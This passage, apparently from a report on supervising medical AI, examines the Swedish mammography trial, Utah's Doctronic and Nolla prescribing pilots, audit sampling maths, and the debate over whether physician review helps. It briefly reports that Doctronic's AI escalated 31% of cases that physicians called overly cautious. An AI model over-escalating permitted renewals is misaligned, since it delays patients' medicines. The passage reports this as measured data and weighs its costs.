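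### How this differs from supervising other clinicians

Physicians are already responsible for patients they haven't interviewed. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants take histories, diagnose and prescribe, and the rules on supervising them vary widely. In some places, nurse practitioners work independently. Elsewhere, they work under a physician's direct supervision or have a written agreement with a physician, who may review some of their charts or prescriptions.

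Vedadi and colleagues consider g-AMIE's design closest to a written agreement that limits what the clinician may do, but it seems stricter than most such agreements. A nurse practitioner can usually tell a patient that he has a sinus infection and treat it during the visit, even if a physician looks at the chart a week later. g-AMIE always has to wait for a physician before doing either. An AI that prescribed before anyone reviewed the case would work more like many nurse practitioners do.

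Supervision varies widely within the Boston clinic. Nurse practitioners see patients without direct oversight. Residents, who are doctors in training, must involve a senior physician in the final plan. A physician watched every line of AMIE's conversations, although the supervisors thought it performed at about the level of a resident.

There are good reasons to supervise an AI more closely than a person with similar test scores. A nurse practitioner can examine the patient, notice that he looks grey and fetch a colleague. She can lose her licence, and her mistakes affect only her own patients.

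Supervision also teaches the person being supervised. A physician who corrects a resident's plan can expect a better one next time, and she can check less as she learns which cases the resident handles well. But correcting g-AMIE's note improves later notes only if the developers use the correction to change the system.

The Boston team changed the model after 50 chats, and a change like that can also make earlier trust in an AI outdated. A clinic that has relaxed its supervision because past chats went well should tighten it again until the new version has also performed well.

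## What happened when services lowered the level of review?

A large randomised trial in Swedish breast screening offers some of the best evidence that a service can reduce clinician review without missing more disease. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there, but in the trial an AI's risk score determined which mammograms needed only one. Utah has approved plans to reduce review much further for prescriptions, until physicians check only a sample of those an AI has already issued. At the last report, physicians in the older of the two programmes described here were still checking every renewal, so nobody yet knows how the lighter review affects patients.

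### One reader or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran within Sweden's breast screening programme and enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. Clinics in the programme invite women every 18 months to two years, or every year if their risk is higher. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had the standard double reading.

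The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If a tenth of examinations score 10, then 1,000 examinations need 1,100 readings, which is 45% fewer than the 2,000 needed when two radiologists read every examination. In the trial, the reading workload fell by 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. It added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

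| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the second from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and the last two from Epocrates.

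The interval cancer rates amount to about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it. That 12% difference could be chance, but the trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. The higher detection rate was not yet clear among the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a gap just within the range of chance.

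The trial tested a reduction from two readers to one. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the result provides little evidence about letting software clear women alone. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas, which may explain much of the gain, so a clinic that used the score only to drop the second reader might do worse.

A low score doesn't rule out cancer either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports a retrospective study of the same software. With the version used in MASAI, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45.0% of interval cancers did. More than half of the interval cancers were therefore in women whose images would have had only one reader. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but the share of interval cancers with that score did not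 increase.

### Why a mammogram is easier to grade than a prescription

The mammography software has one narrow task, and its results can eventually be checked. Biopsies confirm cancers that the radiologists suspected, and later diagnoses reveal many that they missed. Researchers can count both in the same way for each group. Even so, the final results came three years after the last woman enrolled.

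A prescription renewal can be wrong because, for example, the dose is out of date, the patient needs a blood test first, or a different drug would now be better. Two careful physicians can disagree about whether to renew today or ask for the test. A visit note or a reply to a patient is harder still to judge, because it contains many statements and may leave out others.

Harm from a bad renewal is also hard to trace. If the woman with high potassium goes to hospital with an abnormal heart rhythm, her doctors may never connect it to a renewal from an online service. If she stays well, the renewal looks fine even though it was a mistake. Services have no outcome that is as easy to count as interval cancers, so they usually measure how often a physician agrees with the AI.

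### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic, a health technology company, launched its prescription renewal service in Utah in January 2026. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic justifies the service by saying that most of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians and that patients stop taking their medicines when renewals are slow.

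The terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software looks for a more recent prescription in a national prescribing network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and whether she has had the right blood tests. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a drug or change a dose.

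The original list had 192 entries and excluded controlled substances. It included lisinopril and the clot-preventing drugs apixaban and rivaroxaban, but not warfarin, which also prevents clots. The AI must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

Review was to fall in three phases:

| Phase | Patients in the original agreement | What a physician checks |
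|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts of these phases conflict. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, follows the original agreement. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead puts the first threshold at 250 renewals for each drug class, followed by a 10% sample.

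Both thresholds have been correct at different times. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state changed the rule, so each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. If the groups are the nine drug classes on the original list, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches phase two.

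This improves on the old rule. If one renewal in 25 is for a drug that prevents clots, only about ten of the first 250 renewals would be for such drugs. The old rule could have allowed these drugs to be renewed without prior review on the evidence of those ten alone.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes phase-two review as a 10% sample, but the state's signed agreement requires physicians to review every phase-two renewal and starts sampling only in phase three.

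Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the programme was still in phase one. The initial term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory work, according to TechTarget. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

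| What happened | Requests, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed (91%) | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second approved | About 43 |
| Neither physician approved | About 22 |
| AI escalated the case | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation (69%) | 193 |
| Physician called it overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

The actual sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review.

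Overcaution is the safer mistake as long as a physician handles the escalated case, though it may delay a patient's medicine. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That could help, but a threshold loose enough to approve the 87 cases where the AI was overly cautious would probably also approve some of the 193 that physicians thought it was right to escalate. The new approvals would be borderline cases, and the earlier agreement rate provides little evidence about those.

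About three months after launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in each reported disagreement between its AI and a physician as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

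### Agreeing with a physician and being right

The agreement rate rises from 91% to 97% if approval by either physician counts as agreement. But the second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information. A second review of the other 655 cases might have reversed some approvals, so 97% may overstate agreement.

In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that the AI's decisions are within the normal range of medical opinion. It doesn't show the decisions are right, because the physicians and the AI may make the same mistake, such as renewing a drug without a recent blood test.

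The AI and its reviewers may also lack the same facts. Doctronic's reviewers judged the renewals from the information the AI had gathered. If the high potassium result in the earlier lisinopril case never reached the AI, the physician would probably approve the renewal too, and the programme would count the case as a success.

Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, similarly warned in May that the AI's interpretation can be only as good as the information it receives, and that patients sometimes leave out part of their history (Utah Medical Board, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026). The Utah Office of AI Policy had already asked in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record. Its slides for the board list better record access among the changes to the programme.

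A high agreement rate is also easy to reach when most requests are routine. Suppose 95 of 100 renewals are safe. Software that approved all 100 without checking them would agree with a perfect physician 95% of the time and miss all five unsafe requests. Doctronic's AI does more than this, since it escalated more than a quarter of requests. But a programme should report separately how many of the unsafe requests its AI stopped.

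For a stronger test, a physician could decide a random sample of cases with the full record and without seeing the AI's recommendation. This would reduce automation bias and could expose facts that the AI had missed. The state could also follow patients for a few months and compare their hospital visits and abnormal blood tests with those of patients whose own clinics renewed the same drugs. The performance measures in Doctronic's agreement cover approval and agreement rates, technical success, requests for a physician, satisfaction and speed, but include neither of these checks. The company does have to report any harm it learns of and review clinical outcomes once a year.

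### The dispute over the programme

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started, and in April 2026 it called for the programme's immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, including checks on whether the dose is right, whether there are new side effects or interactions, and whether the drug still works. Without one, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

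State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the AI asks the questions a physician would ask, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at its May meeting.

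The state's answer is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the objection to the later phases. The American College of Physicians (2026) made that objection its main concern in a June letter to the board, arguing that agreement rates alone can't show that the AI is safe to use independently. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors or wrongly refuses refills.

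Doctronic has a reasonable reply to part of this. In its proposal to the state, it says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the fair comparison is with the renewals patients get now, which may be much less thorough than the reassessment the board describes. But making that comparison requires an error rate for ordinary renewals, and the programme's performance measures don't include one.

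Patients could also lose a reason to see a doctor. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other problems. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew each drug before seeing a clinician, so some of these visits still happen. Stanford Law School also criticised the limited evidence before launch and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation.

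The criticism has had some effect. The state has brought in outside evaluators, set up a working group with the board, and removed butalbital and flecainide from Doctronic's list. It has also asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals, so the standard it settles on for Doctronic could influence many other services.

### Nolla's first prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's AI goes further than Doctronic's because it can diagnose acne and start a treatment. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews decisions after the AI has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

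The state's published rules set stricter conditions than the patient counts alone. In the first stage, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. To move on, the company must show at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians across hundreds of cases, and the AI must not have missed a single "hard stop", a rule that blocks a prescription or sends the patient to a physician. The rules also describe the final sampling as monthly instead of weekly, covering at least 10% of cases.

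Doctronic's agreement with the state includes how often physicians agree with its system as a measure, but sets no threshold. Doctronic's early results would meet Nolla's 95% threshold if either physician's approval were enough, but not if only the first physician's opinion counted. A threshold is therefore of little use until the state defines how to count agreement.

Acne is a sensible place to start. Nolla's AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. A poor choice often causes irritation that ends when the patient stops using the treatment, whereas the wrong heart drug can kill. The AI is not allowed to prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

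The hard stops cover patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The first 100 patients may include too few of these cases to test the rules well. If 2% of applicants are pregnant, there is a 13% chance that the first 100 include none. Before treating anyone, Nolla could test each rule hundreds of times on simulated patients, including some who mention a pregnancy only in passing.

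The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months from the day its tool becomes available and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

### How much a clean record proves

If physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the same calculation as for the 100 supervised chats in Boston. In general, *n* cases without an error rule out only rates above about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence.

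| Cases without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Serious errors per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100, Nolla's first stage | 3% | 300 |
| 250, Doctronic's first phase | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500, Nolla's first two stages | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250, Doctronic's first two phases in the original agreement | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rates may be much lower. But the limits hold only if the physicians notice every serious error. If they catch 60% of serious errors, finding none in 250 cases rules out only rates above about 2%.

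The acceptable limit on the error rate depends on the harm. A 3% rate of skin irritation might be tolerable, but a 1.2% rate of dangerous renewals (120 in every 10,000) would not be. For drugs that can kill, a state might reasonably want evidence that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 cases with no serious errors.

Doing 30,000 reviews is a lot of work but feasible. At two minutes each, they would take 1,000 hours and cost $120,000 at the earlier assumed rate of $120 an hour. The wait may be a bigger obstacle than the cost, because a service with 100 renewals a day would need ten months. Even a system whose true rate of serious errors is exactly one in 10,000 would probably make at least one in that time and fail the test.

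Phase two can provide this evidence without delaying patients' medicines, because a physician still reads every case. For drugs that prevent clots, the state could keep review before release for much longer, since a correction the next day could come too late.

### What a 10% audit would find

In phase three, total physician reviews would fall by about two thirds. At the early escalation rate, 280 of 1,000 requests would still go to a physician. The AI would release the other 720, and a physician would later check 36 to 72 of them. Readings in the mammography trial fell by 44%, but a radiologist still read every image. In phase three, no physician would ever see most of the AI's renewals.

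If the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month, five of them seriously wrong, and a physician checks 100 at random, the audit has only a 41% chance of including any of the five. Each error has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

| Share of renewals in the audit | Chance of including at least one of five errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 23% |
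| 10% | 41% |
| 45% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

The physician can miss an error even when the audit includes it. If she catches 60% of the errors she reads, the 10% audit has only a 27% chance of finding one. A month in which the audit finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe.

Audits are more likely to include an error the longer they continue. If the error rate stays the same, six months of monthly audits have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 30 errors. But by then, about 30 patients have received a seriously wrong renewal.

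A clinic can improve its odds of reviewing the errors by choosing cases by risk, as the Swedish trial did. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 renewals are for drugs that prevent clots. A random audit of 100 renewals would include about five of them. For the same work, a physician could check all 50 and a random 50 of the remaining 950. If two of the five errors involved those drugs, she would be certain to read both. Her chance of reading at least one of the other three would fall from 27% to 15%, so this approach makes sense only if errors in the chosen group are more dangerous or more common.

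The audit should also include some refusals, because a patient who can't renew a heart drug may be harmed, and a sample of approvals alone would not reveal that harm.

### When to restore full review

If Nolla's programme has a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians automatically go back to reviewing every prescription. Doctronic's agreement allows the state to end the programme at any time, but its review schedule does not include any event that would restore full review.

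A severe adverse event is a late warning because a patient has already come to harm, and the company may never hear about it. Other events could trigger full review sooner:

| Event | Reason to restore full review |
|---|---|
| The company changes the model or its instructions | The earlier clean cases came from a different system |
| The AI misses a hard stop | A basic safeguard has failed |
| The AI suddenly approves many more requests | It may be approving cases it used to escalate |
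| A source of prescriptions or test results fails | The AI may be missing essential facts |
| An audit finds more errors than a preset limit | The error rate may have risen |

Adding a new group of drugs or patients calls for full review of that group only, as Utah now requires for Doctronic's medicines.

Suppose a service accepts minor errors in 1% of renewals, checks 100 renewals a month, and restores full review whenever an audit finds four or more minor errors. If the true rate stays at 1%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the first audit would have about a 74% chance of triggering full review. If it rose to 2%, the chance would be only about 14%, so the service should also add up results over several months. A single serious error should also restore full review, at least until someone has found the cause.

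Restoring full review also requires physicians who are free to do it. A service that has grown to 10,000 renewals a month would need about 333 hours of physician time each month, roughly two full-time doctors. Unless those doctors are on call, the service would have to stop issuing renewals and send patients back to their own clinics, some of which may have no appointments for weeks.

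## Can a clinician's review make the result worse?

Restoring full review makes a service safer only if its physicians remove more errors than they add. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, argues that for some tasks physicians will soon add more errors than they remove, if they don't already. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla.

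### The argument against review

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) argues that language models already outperform physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests within a budget, recommending treatments and managing several chronic diseases. Where AI alone is consistently better than a person alone, it is also better than the two together, so a physician who corrects the AI's work on such tasks is likely to make it worse.

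Emanuel and his co-authors blame this partly on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. They also expect physicians who rely on AI to lose some of the skill they need to judge it. They cite chess as a precedent, where by 2017 programs playing alone had surpassed the best human-program teams.

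Chess is a convenient example because both players see the whole board and the result shows who played better. In medicine, a physician may have noticed something that isn't in the record, and she may never learn whether her decision was right.

The essay doesn't cover surgery, childbirth or other physical procedures. For cognitive work, it predicts that autonomous AI could be ready in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

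Two of the authors have a clear financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. A hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, and that Curai would benefit directly if regulators stopped requiring a human in the loop. These interests are a good reason to check the evidence closely, but they don't make the argument wrong.

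### AI alone against physicians alone

Some of the strongest evidence that AI can diagnose better than physicians appeared two months after the essay, when *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO on October 22, 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the system, which uses a language model to play a panel of clinical experts. It first chooses what to ask and examine, then orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as the results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

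MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

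The *JAMA* article had cited an earlier test in which the system was right about four times as often as physicians working without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In the *Science* figures, the ratio is almost the same for physicians without references (83 to 22), but it falls to 2.3 for physicians who could look things up. It might fall further for specialists working in their own field, since the comparison was with individual general physicians. Even so, rare diseases alone can't explain a gap of 33 points on typical emergency cases.

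The essay also cites results from OpenAI's o3 model, which ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they were tested on from that set. In a trial the essay cites, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting insulin is one of the easier tasks to hand over because it is narrow and has a measurable target.

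### What simulated cases leave out

Dominic King, who heads Microsoft's health unit, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". Microsoft's test partly addresses this problem by making the AI ask for each finding. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an early version of the work, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) criticised tests that use fixed case descriptions and multiple-choice questions for leaving out this step.

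In a simulation, the answer to each question is already reliable. If the AI asks whether a patient's abdomen is tender, it gets an accurate reply, while in a clinic somebody has to press on the abdomen and judge the patient's reaction. Real patients also forget their medicines, play down their drinking and leave before the blood test. A published case has a diagnosis worth publishing, so it can't test whether a system will reassure a healthy person and stop investigating.

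Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier *Science* study that included real emergency department records. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case, it correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus explained the symptoms, because lupus can inflame the heart. The advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on tidy case descriptions, although the model still worked from what staff had written down.

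Evidence is mixed on whether models choose less expensive tests than physicians. Microsoft found that MAI-DxO's investigations cost less than the physicians'. However, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that across 200 cases, models recommended tests and referrals costing 3.2 times as much as the physicians' choices. One likely reason is that Microsoft built its system to take cost into account, which a hospital can't assume an ordinary chatbot will do as well.

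Neither kind of study measures whether patients recover. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji warns that healthcare has often improved a measurable process without improving the outcome. His example is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, where written diagnoses and treatment plans got better but treatment failures did not measurably fall. A reviewing physician's edits could likewise raise a note's score without helping the patient.

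### AI alone against the pair

A system that outperforms a physician can still benefit from her corrections, so the case against review requires evidence on how the two perform together. In the best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave written cases to 50 physicians. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with only conventional sources.

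This is weaker evidence against review than it looks, because many of the physicians may never have seen the answer that scored well. They had to write their own questions to GPT-4, while the researchers gave it the whole case with a carefully written prompt. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did see the model's full analysis and scored about as well as the model alone.

Goh and colleagues ran a second trial, published in 2025, on treatment and other management decisions. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, physicians scored higher with GPT-4 than without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

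The essay relies more heavily on *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them improved the result when the person was stronger but made it worse when the AI was stronger.

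In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their 2024 analysis in *AutoAnalysis* with mostly new studies of generative AI. They found that a human and an AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two alone, compared with 0.23 in the 2024 analysis. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the 2026 figure is a loss of 3.5 points.

This supports the essay, but an average over such varied experiments is a poor guide to any one clinic. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update included AI working alone, and they varied far more than chance would explain. The experiments covered many ways of working together, including creative tasks as well as checking a finished output. Comparing the human-AI pair with whichever scored higher alone also puts the pair at a slight disadvantage, because luck partly determines which score is higher.

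In the update, results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. This suggests an alternative to both full review and no review. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because the experiments with divided work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

A formula shows when the essay's conclusion holds. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *s* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her harmful-edit rate, which is the share of correct outputs she makes worse. The expected-harm rule was based on the assumption that *f* was zero.

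Before review, a share *e* of outputs is wrong. The reviewer misses some of these errors, leaving *e*(1 − *s*), and spoils some of the correct outputs, adding (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore:

*e*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review helps if this is smaller than *e*, which means that the errors she catches must outnumber the ones she adds:

*e* × *s* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Solving for *e* gives the break-even point:

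*e* > *f* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

Suppose a reviewer catches half of the errors and spoils 3% of the correct outputs. The break-even is 0.03 ÷ 0.53, or about 5.7%. For 1,000 outputs, the results are:

| Model's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| 5.7% | 57 | About 28 | About 28 | 57 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 29 | 39 |

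The same physician, working in the same way and with the same care, removes nearly a quarter of the weaker model's errors but almost doubles the better model's. This is because the better model makes fewer errors for her to catch and produces more correct outputs that she might wrongly change.

The break-even depends only on the ratio of *f* to *s*. If a hospital tells its physicians to be more sceptical and both rates double, the break-even stays at 5.7%. Automation bias lowers both rates, since a reviewer who accepts every output neither corrects errors nor spoils correct answers. Algorithm aversion raises both. To make reviewing a better model worthwhile, the reviewer has to get better at telling its errors from its correct answers.

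In the lung pathology study by Guo and colleagues, the pathologists caught 22% of the model's errors, and their final diagnosis was wrong in roughly 6.6% of the readings where the model was right. If those wrong diagnoses count as harmful edits, review would break even at a model error rate of about 23%, ten times the actual rate of 2.3%. But the pathologists were making their own diagnoses with the model's prediction in view. A reviewer who changed a finished report only when she found a clear mistake might make far fewer harmful edits.

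The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's diagnoses also worsened more of them than they improved. Few studies report a harmful-edit rate, and without it a hospital can't tell whether review does more good than harm.

### One grave error against many small ones

Counting errors treats a misspelt street name like a tenfold overdose. To account for severity, let *A* be the average harm that the reviewer prevents by catching an error, and *B* the average harm that she causes with a bad edit. Review then reduces harm if:

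*e* × *s* × *A* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *B*

With the better model in the table, the clinician catches 10 errors but makes 29 outputs worse. Review still reduces harm if the average caught error is about three times as harmful as the average bad edit.

For example, one of the ten caught errors might be an overdose that would have caused $50,000 of harm, and the other nine might be slips worth $100 each. If the 29 bad edits also cause $100 of harm each, she prevents $50,900 of harm and causes $2,900. Harm to patients falls by $48,000, even though the outputs now contain nearly twice as many errors. That is far more than the $4,000 cost of 1,000 two-minute reviews at $120 an hour.

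Review can also make the result worse if a reviewer fixes many minor errors but introduces a serious one. For example, a physician who finds a message too long might delete a correct warning to go to hospital if the pain returns. A clinic can reduce this risk by letting reviewers correct wording freely but asking them to give a reason before they remove a warning or change a drug, dose or diagnosis.

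### What the reviewer knows and where the model fails

Professional bodies reject the essay's conclusion. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who leads the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Many people probably wouldn't, but their preference isn't evidence that a physician's edits make the diagnosis more accurate.

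A physician may know something the model doesn't. She may have seen the patient struggle for breath on the way from the waiting room, or heard from his wife that he stopped taking his tablets. Her correction then adds new information rather than a second opinion on the same information. This is a much stronger argument for review by a clinician who has met the patient than for review by one who sees only what the AI collected, as in Doctronic's prescription renewals.

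The physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors when it starts from a curated set of facts, but he doubted that patients could supply those facts. He cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case. In a reply that appears in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople in the study were passing on somebody else's symptoms, so "the worst headache of my life" could become "a bad headache". They expect a real patient to describe the headache correctly.

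They also cite Zeltzer's study of 461 real online visits. An AI questioned the patients and recommended treatment, and physicians with access to its recommendations made worse recommendations than the AI did. Real visits are closer to ordinary care than written vignettes are. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises the study for covering simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and for letting judges see whether each recommendation came from the AI or a physician. Some physicians with access to the AI's recommendation may never have read it, and their visits can't show whether review made it worse.

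The AI in that study gave no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. Its results on the other 79% looked good partly because physicians handled the cases it left out. Withholding low-confidence answers in this way is called selective prediction, and the study supports removing review from some cases rather than all of them.

An average can hide the cases where review is still needed. The *JAMA* authors acknowledge that a few recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better, including on cases with atypical features. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have atypical symptoms. The model is wrong about 12 of them and about 8 of the other 900, so its overall error rate is 2%. With the same reviewer as before:

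| Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 29 | 39 |
| The 100 atypical ones | 6 | 3 | 17 |

The model's error rate on the atypical cases is 12%, well above the break-even rate, so review helps there. On the others it is under 1%, and review makes the result worse. The *JAMA* paper could be right about the average patient, but a clinic that dropped all review would still be making a mistake. The clinic needs a way to recognise atypical cases, though, and the reviewer may catch fewer errors in them because they are harder for her too.

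### When there is no single right answer

All these calculations assume that someone can mark an output as right or wrong. This is often possible for a diagnosis, but whether a treatment plan is right depends on what the patient wants and which risks they will accept.

In an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and records (summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). But patients often differ from the people in the trials behind a guideline, because they have several diseases, little support at home or different goals. Parsons and Rodman write that "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine", and they want a clinician to take responsibility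 for doing so. Parsons declares no financial interest, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

When a study scores treatment plans against a guideline, some of the edits it counts as harmful may be good decisions. For example, a model follows the guideline and recommends an anti-clotting drug for an 86-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat. He has fallen four times this year, and he tells his doctor that he fears a bleed more than a stroke. If she leaves the drug out after discussing both risks with him, the study would count her change as a harmful edit.

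This doesn't justify every deviation. A doctor who leaves out the drug because she overestimates the danger of falls has made an ordinary mistake, even if she calls it judgement. The model could also ask the patient about his falls and fears. Emanuel and Baker-Butler would say that physicians' other contributions must be worth more than the accuracy lost by involving them.

Parsons and Rodman respond that an AI has no stake in the outcome, while a clinician who is accountable for it and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently. They add that she truly owns the decision only if she still reasons about it. Their argument therefore supports having a physician choose the treatment with the patient, but not having her sign a plan she has barely read. It is also compatible with letting an AI make some diagnoses alone, which would be the kind of division of labour that did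 better in *AutoAnalysis*.

### If reviewers lose their skill

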